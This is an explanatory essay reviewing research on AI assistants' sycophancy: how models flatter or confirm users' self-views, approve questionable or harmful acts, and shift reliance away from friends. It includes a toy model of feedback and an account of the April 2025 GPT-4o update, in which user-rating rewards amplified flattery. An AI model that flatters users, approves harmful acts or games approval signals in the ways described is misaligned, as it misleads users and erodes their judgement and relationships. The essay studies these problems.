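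The assistant may also back down, as models often do on factual questions when a user objects. Colin then hears it defend him at first and later concede that he has a point. He may find this more persuasive than immediate agreement, because the assistant seems to have changed its mind after hearing the facts.

Or he may ask the chatbot again. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants felt that the chatbot would validate her whatever she said. If a chatbot says "you're doing fine" to 95 per cent of people who are doing fine and 90 per cent of people who aren't, hearing it multiplies the odds of doing fine by only 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. Someone who was 50 per cent sure should now be about 51 per cent sure, and asking the same chatbot again adds hardly anything. This may be one reason the comfort doesn't last.

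Vecchione and colleagues report that users kept seeking reassurance they knew to be sycophantic, because it was available, cheap and free of judgment. Many had written instructions telling the chatbot not to flatter them. Follow-up questions can also make it harder to stop. Several participants complained that every answer came with one, and one participant complained that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word".

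### Rewriting negative thoughts

An assistant can also try to reframe the negative thought. *Rewriting the Self* tested a tool that did this with people's own writing. In the summer of 2024, 28 people wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o looked for distorted thinking in their accounts and rewrote them more constructively, still in the first person. A sentence like "I'm a complete failure for missing that deadline" might become one about a setback and a chance to learn. Participants rated their feelings and the text before and after reading the new version.

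| What participants rated | Scale | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 1–5 | −0.61 |
| Intensity of emotion | 1–10 | −1.39 |
| Positive emotion | 1–5 | +0.05 |
| How well the text fits the person they are now | 1–5 | −1.29 |
| How well the text fits the person they want to be | 1–5 | +0.61 |
| How much the text feels like their own | 1–5 | −1.93 |

People felt less bad after reading the new version, but they recognised themselves in it less. The drop in the last row is unsurprising, since a computer had rewritten their text. The drop in how well the text fitted their current selves is more worrying for anyone hoping to change a harsh self-view, because a person can enjoy a kinder description without thinking it is about them.

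Some people found the gap itself unpleasant. One man was upset because his visa prevented him from visiting his family. The new version suggested that he could find ways to stay connected. He called this "empty talk" and said the tool made him feel inadequate by implying that he should have steps he could take. Another participant said that so much positivity made "my dark side seem even darker". In both cases, the more hopeful text set a new standard that the person felt they didn't meet.

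Smaller changes could work better. One participant was impressed that the tool had used the word "often", because a flat statement would have felt too absolute. In Colin's case, that would mean changing "I never finish anything" to "I often leave things unfinished". The new sentence is still unflattering, but it is more accurate and allows for the nine projects he completed. Another participant, who had been blaming herself, was somewhat reassured to read that she had already done something and that there were reasons she had missed her goal.

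The researchers use self-verification theory to explain why people found the new version validating when it resembled their existing view. They suggest that a tool could sometimes simply reflect people's thoughts back kindly, without trying to change them. That might suit someone who needs to calm down after a bad day. But if the thought is "I never finish anything", reflecting it back kindly could also make it seem more reasonable.

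The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the emotional improvement came from the reframing. Participants gave their first ratings just after writing about something stressful, and some may have calmed down anyway. None reported a current mental health diagnosis, and 27 of the 28 were graduate students. Someone with severe depression might find the hopeful version even harder to recognise, or might benefit more from it.

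### Chatbots that seem to help

People with diagnoses have given more encouraging accounts. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in Britain who had conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder and used chatbots for support. A 50-year-old man with depression and anxiety said ChatGPT kept reminding him of what he was achieving, including caring part-time for his mother, and that he was "not just wasting my time or wasting my life".

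This is almost the reverse of what might happen to Colin. The chatbot brought up facts about the man's life that contradicted his low opinion of himself. He could check them, which he couldn't do with a general remark that he was a wonderful person. Another man, who was worried about work, said ChatGPT asked whether he had spoken to anyone else and whether he could talk to his manager. A chatbot that only reassured him would have been less likely to send him to someone who knew the situation.

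The participants thought chatbots were useful for everyday worries and loneliness but inadequate for crises and trauma. Purohit and Heuer chose people who were already using a chatbot for support, so people who felt worse after trying one had probably stopped and were less likely to be included. They also left out people with diagnoses such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

Better evidence of benefit comes from programmes built for the purpose. Woebot, which predates today's assistants, offers short daily conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Purohit and Heuer report that it significantly reduced symptoms of depression over two weeks in a controlled trial. Heavier users of Wysa, a similar programme, reported greater improvement than lighter users. This evidence is weaker because people who are getting better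 may also find it easier to keep using an app.

Woebot selects its replies from a fixed collection, so it can't agree that Colin is hopeless unless someone has written a reply that says so. A general assistant composes its answers, so it can discuss his bookcase in detail but can also go wrong in ways nobody planned. The Woebot trial shows that people can benefit from this kind of conversation with software, but it is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT or Claude would have the same effect. Vecchione and colleagues add that company employees with a financial stake in the product did all or most of the work in several of the early chatbot studies.

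Giesler and colleagues suggest that cognitive therapy may help partly by making depressed people less certain of their harsh self-views. People mainly seek confirmation of beliefs they are sure of, so someone who starts to doubt a harsh self-view may become more willing to hear something good about themselves. A chatbot that asked Colin how he knew that he never finished anything might make him less certain of it, even if he went on rating himself just as low. Trials that record only symptoms can't detect this change in certainty, because someone may sleep better and have more energy while remaining just as sure that they are a failure.

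## Would years with such an assistant fix a self-image in place?

Assistants with memory are too new for anyone to have spent ten years with one. But people spend decades with spouses and friends who remember what they say about themselves, and psychologists have studied how such partners affect a person's self-image. Some partners keep it as it is, while others help the person change.

### Partners who undo unwelcome feedback

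In 1985 Swann and Predmore studied couples who had been together for 18 months on average. According to Swann, in *Identity Negotiation*, they separated each couple and asked one partner to describe the other. The person described took a bogus personality test, then went to a room where either their partner or a stranger was waiting. An experimenter came in with "results" that contradicted how the person saw themselves, so someone with a low opinion of themselves heard something favourable. The pair then talked for five minutes, and the person rated themselves again.

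Talking to a stranger gave people no protection against the false results. Those who talked to a partner who saw them as they saw themselves hardly changed their self-image. Partners who saw them differently also offered some protection, but less. Partners who shared a person's low self-opinion counteracted praise just as effectively as partners who shared a high one counteracted criticism. If a test told Colin that he was unusually persistent, five minutes with a wife who shared his view that he never finishes anything might be enough to undo the test's effect.

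People who are very sure of their self-views more often have partners who see them the same way, so certainty might explain part of the result. The comparison with strangers makes this less likely, because certainty should have helped people resist the test results in a stranger's company too.

In 1998, De La Ronde and Swann used the term "partner verification" for the way people restore "shattered images" of those close to them. Ashokkumar and Swann cite that paper as evidence that married people with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who judged them favourably. Over many years, that could matter more than any single conversation, because someone who drifts away from people who disagree with their self-image will end up surrounded by people who agree with it.

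Swann describes a study that followed college students for a semester. Their roommates gradually came to see them as they saw themselves, and this effect was stronger than the roommates' influence on the students' self-views. A friend's opinion of Colin may therefore partly reflect Colin's opinion of himself.

In *The Trouble with Change* (1997), Swann applied these findings to therapy. He imagines a woman who learns in therapy to take pride in her strengths, then goes home to a husband who is contemptuous of her. She may lose her new view of herself that same evening. If she keeps it, her husband may press her to go back to her old self or to give up therapy.

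Swann argues that a self-view changes permanently only if the person reorganises how they see themselves and the people around them start treating them accordingly. Other people usually start the change. When a graduate student joins the faculty or a single person marries, others begin to treat them differently, and their self-views then change to match.

### Partners who help people change

The same closeness can also help a person change. A person's ideal self is the set of skills, traits and resources they would like to have. In what psychologists call the Michelangelo phenomenon, a partner sees and treats someone in ways that fit that ideal, and the person moves towards it. The name comes from Michelangelo's description of sculpture as releasing a figure already asleep in the stone. In *Close partner as sculptor of the ideal self*, Drigotas, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) found strong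 associations between such treatment and movement towards the ideal self in four studies.

*The Michelangelo Phenomenon* (Rusbult, Finkel and Kumashiro, 2009) describes a later study in which researchers filmed married couples discussing a goal that mattered to each of them. Trained coders rated how much each partner helped, for instance by clarifying plans or offering assistance. Four months later, people whose partners had been more helpful were more likely to say they had achieved their goals. In another study, participants reported more progress when a friend of theirs described their dating partner as supportive, so the link wasn't just due to happy people rating everything highly.

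These are still correlations. Someone with an easy goal, or who is already getting somewhere, is easier to encourage.

This kind of support differs from flattery. In a study of 25 attributes, encouragement predicted progress when it concerned qualities the person wanted to have. Encouragement of generally desirable qualities made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for encouragement of the qualities the person wanted. Telling Ruth that she is generous may please her, but asking what she wants her next story to do should help her more.

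A partner can support someone's ideal and still confirm how they see themselves now. Rusbult and colleagues found that each contributed separately, and they argue that helping someone towards an ideal requires understanding who they are now as well as who they want to become. A partner who wants to help Colin become reliable has to know which projects he abandons and that he thinks he abandons them all. Partners can also push people towards the wrong ideal. When partners encouraged qualities they aspired to themselves, regardless of what the other person wanted, both the person and the relationship tended to do worse.

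An assistant may have a good deal of information about its user's ideals. In the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues collected, entries about desires and goals far outnumbered entries about beliefs. A model given "wants to become someone who sees things through" might plan differently for Colin than one given only "struggles to complete projects".

### How an assistant differs from a spouse

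In Swann and Predmore's study, the participants' partners were in the room within minutes of the feedback. A spouse is often at work or asleep when bad news or praise arrives, but an assistant is almost always available. If Colin's Italian teacher writes that he is one of her most dependable students, he could discuss it with the assistant before anyone else has heard. That gives the assistant more chances either to explain the compliment away or to help him take it in.

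Their memories differ too. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) contrasts human memory, which people reorganise around their current goals and self-concept, with AI memory, which companies often organise around aims such as keeping customers. A wife who has watched Colin change may forget what he said about the bookcase, or come to tell it as a joke, while the assistant's stored note keeps its wording until the software or the user changes it.

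An assistant's exact recall could also correct a user's self-image. Swann describes an experiment in which people listened to someone make favourable and unfavourable statements about them. Those who thought they were dislikeable remembered more of the unfavourable ones. A complete record would remind them of the favourable statements they forgot, but assistants that save only selected details from conversations often leave these out.

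A spouse also knows things the person hasn't told them. Colin's wife watched him put up the fence, so when he says he never finishes anything, she can point to the fence. The roommates needed a semester to adopt the students' views of themselves, but an assistant starts with Colin's view of himself because, unless it can check his files, he is its main source.

Finally, a spouse has to live with the half-painted hall. Swann notes that people tend to feel their partners' faults reflect on them, and so have little patience with those faults. That impatience can turn into rejection, but it also gives Colin a reason to finish painting. Neither an assistant nor a therapist loses anything if the hall stays as it is. According to Swann, having less at stake makes it easier for therapists to acknowledge a patient's shortcomings while accepting the patient. But a therapist is there to help the patient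 change, and Colin may never have asked his assistant for that.

### A simple model

The simple arithmetic model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how confirmation and flattery could add up over many conversations. It does not describe any real assistant.

Let s be a person's self-view on a scale from 0 to 100, and let a be the rating that the evidence warrants. In each round the person hears feedback f and moves part of the way towards it:

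change in s = k(f − s)

f = c·s + (1 − c)·a + b.

Here k is how readily the person responds to feedback. The weight on confirmation, c, runs from 0 for an assistant that goes only by the evidence to 1 for one that only repeats the person's own view. The flattery added on top is b. Putting the second line into the first gives

change in s = k(1 − c) × (a + b/(1 − c) − s).

As long as c is below 1, the self-view therefore settles at a + b/(1 − c), covering a fraction k(1 − c) of the remaining distance in each round.

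Suppose the evidence warrants 60 for both Colin's finishing and Ruth's writing. Colin starts at 30, Ruth starts at 80, and k is 0.1.

| Confirmation (c) | Flattery (b) | Colin after ten rounds | Ruth after ten rounds | Both settle at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 49.5 | 67.0 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 35.5 | 76.3 | 60 |
| 0 | 5 | 52.8 | 70.2 | 65 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 40.1 | 80.9 | 85 |

Without flattery, confirmation delays correction but doesn't prevent it. Colin needs about 7 rounds to get halfway to an accurate view if c is 0, and about 34 if c is 0.8. The delay may not matter much if each round is a conversation, but if each is a yearly appraisal at work, 34 rounds would take him past retirement.

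Flattery alone shifts the end point by only 5 points, but confirmation multiplies it. Once Ruth has absorbed 5 points of flattery, the assistant reflects 4 of them back as part of her own view and adds another 5. It later reflects back 3.2 of those 4, and so on, until the total reaches 25. Ruth already overrates her writing, so the combination moves her further from the truth.

The same flattery helps Colin for a long time. His view of himself becomes accurate after about 39 rounds, sooner than it would with confirmation alone, but as the flattery continues, he comes to overrate himself.

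The model assumes that the evidence is fixed, but it isn't. If Colin turns down every long project because the assistant agrees that he can't manage one, his record may come to match his belief. A partner of the Michelangelo kind would instead raise both a and s.

### Feedback that people dismiss

The model also assumes that people respond in proportion to how far the feedback is from their own view, but often they don't. Swann reviews several experiments in which people accepted feedback as valid only if it fitted their self-views, and thought evaluators who gave such feedback were more perceptive.

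Suppose Colin ignores any feedback more than 20 points from his own rating. An assistant that goes only by the evidence rates him 60, which is 30 points away, so he stays at 30. With c at 0.5, the assistant rates him 45. He accepts that, and after ten rounds he rates himself 42. With c at 0.8, he still reaches 35.5. Of the three, the assistant with c at 0.5 now brings his self-rating closest to the evidence.

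A complete refusal to listen is probably too extreme an assumption. Swann wrote in 1987 that he had not yet met participants so certain of their self-views that they rejected contrary feedback outright. Suppose instead that k shrinks steadily with distance, from 0.1 for feedback that matches Colin's view to zero for feedback 40 points away. After ten rounds, the frank assistant and the one that meets him halfway have both brought him to about 39. Discounting therefore weakens the case against moderate confirmation, but not the case against an assistant that mostly agrees with him, which gets him only to about 35.

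Small doses of flattery are also harder to dismiss than large ones. If an assistant confirms 80 per cent of Colin's view and adds 5 points, it gives him a score of 41, which is close enough to his own view for him to believe.

### Profiles that fall behind

So far the assistant has always had the current self-view, but a stored profile may be months old. Suppose the software recorded Colin's view at 30 and never updated it. With c at 0.8 and no flattery, every answer is then 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60, or 36. Colin's self-view settles there, well short of 60, whereas confirming his current view would only delay the correction.

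The result is worse if something else has already changed his mind. Suppose a good year at work has brought Colin to an accurate 60. The assistant still tells him 36, and ten rounds of that bring him down to about 44. This resembles the case of the woman whose husband undoes her therapy, except that the cause is an old note in the software, not contempt.

One advantage of an old profile is that flattery can't build on itself. With the same settings and 5 points of flattery, a profile fixed at Ruth's original 80 would hold her at 81, compared with 85 if the software kept updating it.

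Occasional updates remove most of the problem. If the software revised Colin's profile every ten rounds, the first ten would take him to 33.9, compared with 35.5 under constant updating, and he would still eventually reach 60. Whether the system ever removes old entries matters more than how often it updates the profile. Sun and colleagues say that commercial memory systems tend to keep them. If a system drops an entry only when the user directly contradicts it, as in their pilot, Colin's old entries may stay, because people rarely announce that they have started to think better of themselves.

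### When other people become less satisfying

An assistant is only one source of feedback. If c is 0.8 for Colin's assistant and 0.2 for his friends, and he hears equally from both, the average is 0.5 and he moves from 30 to 42 in ten rounds. If three quarters of his feedback comes from the assistant, he reaches only 39. The assistant could therefore slow correction by taking up more of his attention, even if it became no more agreeable.

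In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Lujain Ibrahim of Oxford and colleagues tested whether this might happen. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o, then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

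In their main study, the researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI were to complete 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where approval could do harm. Because GPT-4o tended to validate people even without instructions to do so, the researchers added a second step to remove validating language from the neutral version's answers.

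| Outcome | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions (1–7) | 5.51 against 5.70 (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | no significant difference (d = −0.03) |
| Lead of close friends and family over AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale (d = 0.19) |
| How much better other people understood them than the AI did | 0.13 points against 0.56 |

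People saw others as much as before but were slightly less satisfied with their company. So three weeks of sycophancy did not remove other people as a source of correction, though it may have made participants less inclined to use it. Ruth, for example, can have dinner with her friends as often as ever but stop asking them about her stories. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one of the four main outcomes, which is a reason to wait for another study before relying on this result.

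Ibrahim and colleagues reset the AI's memory after every conversation, but people still felt better understood by it as the weeks went on. So an assistant doesn't need a profile of the user to compete with friends.

In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships on five days. Those whose AI drew on earlier conversations became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but so did those whose AI remembered nothing. This suggests that the conversations caused the change, not the AI's memory. The study had no group without an AI, so answering the same questions twice might also have contributed. A third group, whose AI used a profile from a questionnaire, did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. The researchers suggest that this AI felt more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person.

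Other studies have mixed results. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) assigned people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and reports that AI support shifts people's preferences even when they haven't chosen it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites an experiment in which participants socialised slightly less over time. It also cites a 12-week study of 28 new users of the companion chatbot Replika, in which active users came to like spending time with other people more. The Replika study is weak evidence because it had so few users and no comparison group, but it suggests that talking to a chatbot can go along with wanting more company.

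### Self-views over several weeks

Some of these studies also asked people to rate themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues found that after three weeks, people with the sycophantic AI rated themselves no more favourably against the average person than those with the neutral AI (d = 0.06). They seemed to rate themselves slightly more favourably against particular people in their lives, but that difference could have been due to chance (d = 0.11). Rathje and colleagues had found inflated self-ratings straight after a single chat. Either the effect fades, or it depends on the conversation, as Ibrahim's participants discussed decisions they had reason to doubt.

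*Tailored to you* measured self-efficacy, a person's general belief that they can cope with what comes up. After five days, people whose AI remembered them did not differ from the others on this measure. The study comes closer to testing the effects of memory than the sycophancy studies do, but the AI had at most four earlier conversations to remember.

A slightly longer study followed users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) asked 1,284 new users how much they agreed with the statement "I have special abilities that others do not". On a scale from 1 to 4, the average was 2.19 at the start and 2.18 after four weeks, during which the typical user opened the app on 19 days. Satisfaction with life and relationships rose a little over the four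 weeks.

That is mildly reassuring about flattery, at least from a chatbot designed for this purpose. But three of the four researchers work for the company behind Ash, the study had no comparison group, and the analysis included only people who were still answering questions in the fourth week. A single question about special abilities also wouldn't detect a change in someone like Colin.

None of these results is direct evidence on whether an assistant fixes a self-image in place, because no one tested how people responded to evidence against their self-views. Researchers would also expect steady ratings without an assistant. Swann cites research that found self-conceptions and related traits held steady for as long as 35 years, and says therapists often fail to change them in months of intensive work.

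### What would settle the question

A convincing study would follow people using the same assistant, some with memory and some without, for at least a year, and test every few months how they respond to evidence that contradicts how they see themselves.

If self-images were becoming entrenched, the group with memory would respond less, and the difference would grow over the months. Researchers could then delete the profile for half of that group to find out whether it was responsible. If those people became easier to persuade again, the assistant had been holding the belief in place. If they didn't, either the belief had become firmer on its own or the people around them had come to share it.

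If people in the group with memory responded about as much as those in the group without it, or more, that would be evidence against the idea that memory entrenches a self-image, but only if the study were large enough. Suppose individual responses vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between groups would be about 3 points either way, so a result near zero would rule out a difference much larger than that. With 40 in each group, the margin would be about 9 points, and a result near zero could not rule out a sizable difference.

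Researchers would need to report results separately for people who overrate themselves and people who underrate themselves. If an assistant made Ruth harder to persuade and Colin easier to persuade, the two changes could cancel out in the average.

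## Which style of feedback do people choose from an assistant?

An assistant can affect Colin's view of himself only if he keeps using it. Developers also train assistants partly on what users like, so the feedback people prefer now affects what others get later. Since 2025, researchers have tested these preferences several times, usually by comparing an assistant that agrees with users to one that doesn't.

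### How often models side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done. They used 3,027 requests for everyday advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature. One Reddit user had hung rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the models sided with the user in 51 per cent of the Reddit disputes and approved of 47 per cent of the potentially harmful acts.

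When giving everyday advice, AI models approved of users' actions more than twice as often as humans did. The humans, who were professional columnists and Reddit users whose answers had won the most votes, approved 39 per cent of the time. In the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models approved 77 to 94 per cent of the time, with an average of about 87 per cent. Cheng and colleagues write that the models approved 49 per cent more often than humans, but this figure is a difference in percentage points. A relative rise of 49 per cent would put the models' rate at only 58 per cent. The news site The Decoder also reads the published chart as showing a difference in percentage points.

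These rates leave out roughly 70 per cent of the answers from both models and humans, which neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. If we count every answer in the preprint's tables, the models openly approved about 25 per cent of the time and humans 12 per cent. The models openly disapproved 3 per cent of the time and humans 19 per cent, so people were about six times as likely to tell someone that they did wrong. The tests date from March to August 2025, so newer assistants may behave differently.

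### Ratings after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined being at fault in one of four disputes, such as announcing a pregnancy at the home of a relative who had just had a miscarriage, and read one response. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o. Each person got either approval or disapproval of what they had done, chosen at random. The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval, on scales of about seven points.

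| What participants rated | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
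| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When people discussed their own conflicts, approval made them about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. Some participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among these, 75 per cent of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read approval.

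In the second experiment, half the participants believed that a human had written the response. They trusted it more and rated it more highly than those who believed an AI had written it, but approval affected both groups' judgment of the conflict about equally.

In the live chats, one version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither version gave neutral answers, because the researchers had found that people often took these as approval. Participants may therefore have preferred the first version because they liked the approval or just because they disliked the condemnation. Half a point in rated quality is a fairly modest preference given how harsh the alternative was.

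### When a more balanced assistant is available

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants, for three turns each. One assistant affirmed the person's views, one challenged them and one stayed neutral. When asked which assistant they most wanted to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the affirming one.

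People who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging assistant more often called its advice objective. But someone who thinks well of themselves can feel understood by a flatterer, so we can't tell from the first reason whether they wanted praise or confirmation.

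Memory alone doesn't seem to make an assistant more likeable. In *Tailored to you*, people whose AI drew on earlier conversations rated it no higher for friendliness, kindness or pleasantness than people whose AI did not (d = −0.06).

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An objective version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. Two sycophantic versions had instructions to support the user's views, one mildly and one strongly, and the baseline had no such instructions. Each of 200 people used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics.

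The objective version scored significantly lower than all three other versions on respect and satisfaction, and lower than the baseline on trust. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. However, it was by far the most reliable in separate tests where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. It ended up with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the baseline and 8.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic version.

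The two sycophantic versions scored no better with users than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already so agreeable. In one test, Naveed and Fain compared feedback on the same work with and without the user claiming to have written it. Excluding ties, the baseline's feedback was more positive with the claim in 79.5 per cent of comparisons, and the objective version's in 64.4 per cent.

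Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they didn't vary tone and agreement separately. People may have disliked the objective version's opinions or only its tone. An assistant that disagreed more gracefully might have scored as well as the others.

### Why users also complain about flattery

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Many users found the flattery irritating. One wanted to scream because every technical answer began by praising the question. About 8 per cent of the discussion concerned instructions for making the model less sycophantic. Some people had learnt to skip the compliments, and others had moved to a different assistant.

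Even so, Noshin and colleagues counted about as much positive discussion of the behaviour (10.0 per cent) as negative (9.5 per cent). They estimated these shares by searching for emotional words, which is a rough method. People who post about flattery also probably feel more strongly about it than most users do.

The evidence conflicts partly because what people say they want can differ from what they choose. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they looked for in advice, the respondents said they wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI. But in another group, people who talked to a sycophantic AI rated it higher on both than people who talked to a neutral one, and no higher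 for information. The title of *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits* (Caddy, 2026) quotes a user who evidently enjoys the AI's responses despite finding them sycophantic.

This explanation has limits. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they would return, but nobody checked whether they did. A user who rewrites ChatGPT's instructions or switches to a competitor has acted on the complaint, so there are revealed preferences on both sides.

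The kind of flattery also matters. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot running GPT-4o. The chatbot either changed its position to match the person's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it either complimented the person or kept a neutral tone. Participants rated how authentic it seemed from 1 to 7.

| | Came round to the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
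|---|---|---|
| **Paid compliments** | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| **Neutral tone** | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic if it also complimented people, and more authentic if it didn't. People trusted the chatbot more when it seemed authentic. But compliments made the chatbot seem more like human company, which was also associated with greater trust.

The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues fits this pattern. Moral trust rose by 0.61 points for responses in a neutral tone, but according to estimates in their preprint, approval written in the tone of a close friend brought no rise. Ruth may roll her eyes if an assistant calls her story a masterpiece, but if it remarks drily that the dialogue makes the second half work, she may take that as an honest opinion, whether or not it is true.

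People also want different feedback in different conversations. A compliment only delays the answer for a programmer fixing a bug, but someone upset after a quarrel may be asking because they want kind words. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) describes a similar split among LGBTQ+ people. Some called chatbots "pandering" or complained of a "yes man", while others valued the affirmation, often because they had no comparable support from people.

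Growing tired of repeated flattery seems a less likely explanation, because over the 12 conversations in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people continued to find the sycophantic AI more helpful than others found the neutral one. Twelve conversations may still be too few to show this effect, since some people have that many in a day.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward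 signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the good results with users.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that the updated model was too agreeable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Such a model could have agreed with Colin's harsh view of himself as readily as with Ruth's flattering one. OpenAI says memory made the effects worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased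 sycophancy in general.

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how such feedback can tip the balance. Suppose a frank answer earns 1 point more than a flattering one on the main signal, while the flattering answer earns 2 points more in thumbs ratings. Take a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, and set β, the strength of the training, to 1. If developers use only the main signal, the trained model flatters 27 per cent of the time. If thumbs ratings make up 40 per cent of the reward, the flattering answer leads by

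0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points,

and the model flatters 55 per cent of the time. The users' tastes are the same in both cases. Only the weight that developers give them has changed.

Timing also matters, because a rating given right away records how the answer felt to read but not what happened when the user relied on it. Ruth can click thumbs-up seconds after an assistant calls her story exceptional. When the magazine rejects the story four months later, she is unlikely to go back and change her rating.

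Developers who choose a single default style can also impose a small majority's preference on everyone. If a company gave all its users the sycophantic style that most participants chose in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the 45.4 per cent who picked a different assistant would get it too.

### What self-verification theory predicts

The theory predicts that Colin will be freer with an assistant than with a new friend or a date to choose answers that match his view of himself, because an assistant can't reject him.

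People will probably prefer praise in quick exchanges, as they did in the older experiments when they were rushed or distracted. Colin might reward praise when he taps a button between two meetings, but want the assistant to agree with him when he spends an evening discussing what is wrong with him.

The way Colin gives his opinion could also matter. People showed more self-verification when they had to choose between pieces of feedback than when they rated each piece. OpenAI uses both thumbs-up buttons, which resemble ratings, and side-by-side comparisons, which resemble choices. If the older pattern holds, Colin could give a kind answer a thumbs-up but still pick a harsher one when he sees them together.

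Colin also has less reason to worry that praise will bring high expectations, since a chatbot won't be disappointed if he drops his Italian course. The worry becomes reasonable again with an agent that can act for him, because if it treats him as highly disciplined, it may book the intensive course and schedule his homework for six in the morning.

Most people have positive self-views, so any wish for harsh feedback will be hard to see in ratings pooled from all users. A model trained on the average rating will learn to praise Colin too. A model that adapted to each user's ratings could instead learn to agree with his negative view of himself.

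Noshin and colleagues' findings give some reason to doubt these predictions. The Reddit users who valued ChatGPT's affirmation included people with low self-esteem, who should have been suspicious of it if the theory is right. But some affirmation may not contradict a negative self-view. One mental health worker praised GPT-4o for saying, for example, that it took immense courage to seek support. Someone can accept that and still believe they are in a bad way.

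### How to test the predictions

None of these AI experiments sorted participants by how they already saw themselves, and no other AI study appears to have done so before asking which feedback people prefer. Cheng and colleagues took account of age, gender, attitudes to AI and personality, including neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel low that often goes with low self-esteem. Neuroticism did not significantly change how much people preferred approval, but the personality questionnaire had only ten items for five traits, and neuroticism is at best a rough substitute for a self-view. Ibrahim and colleagues found that friendships, agreeableness and trust in AI advice did not alter their main results.

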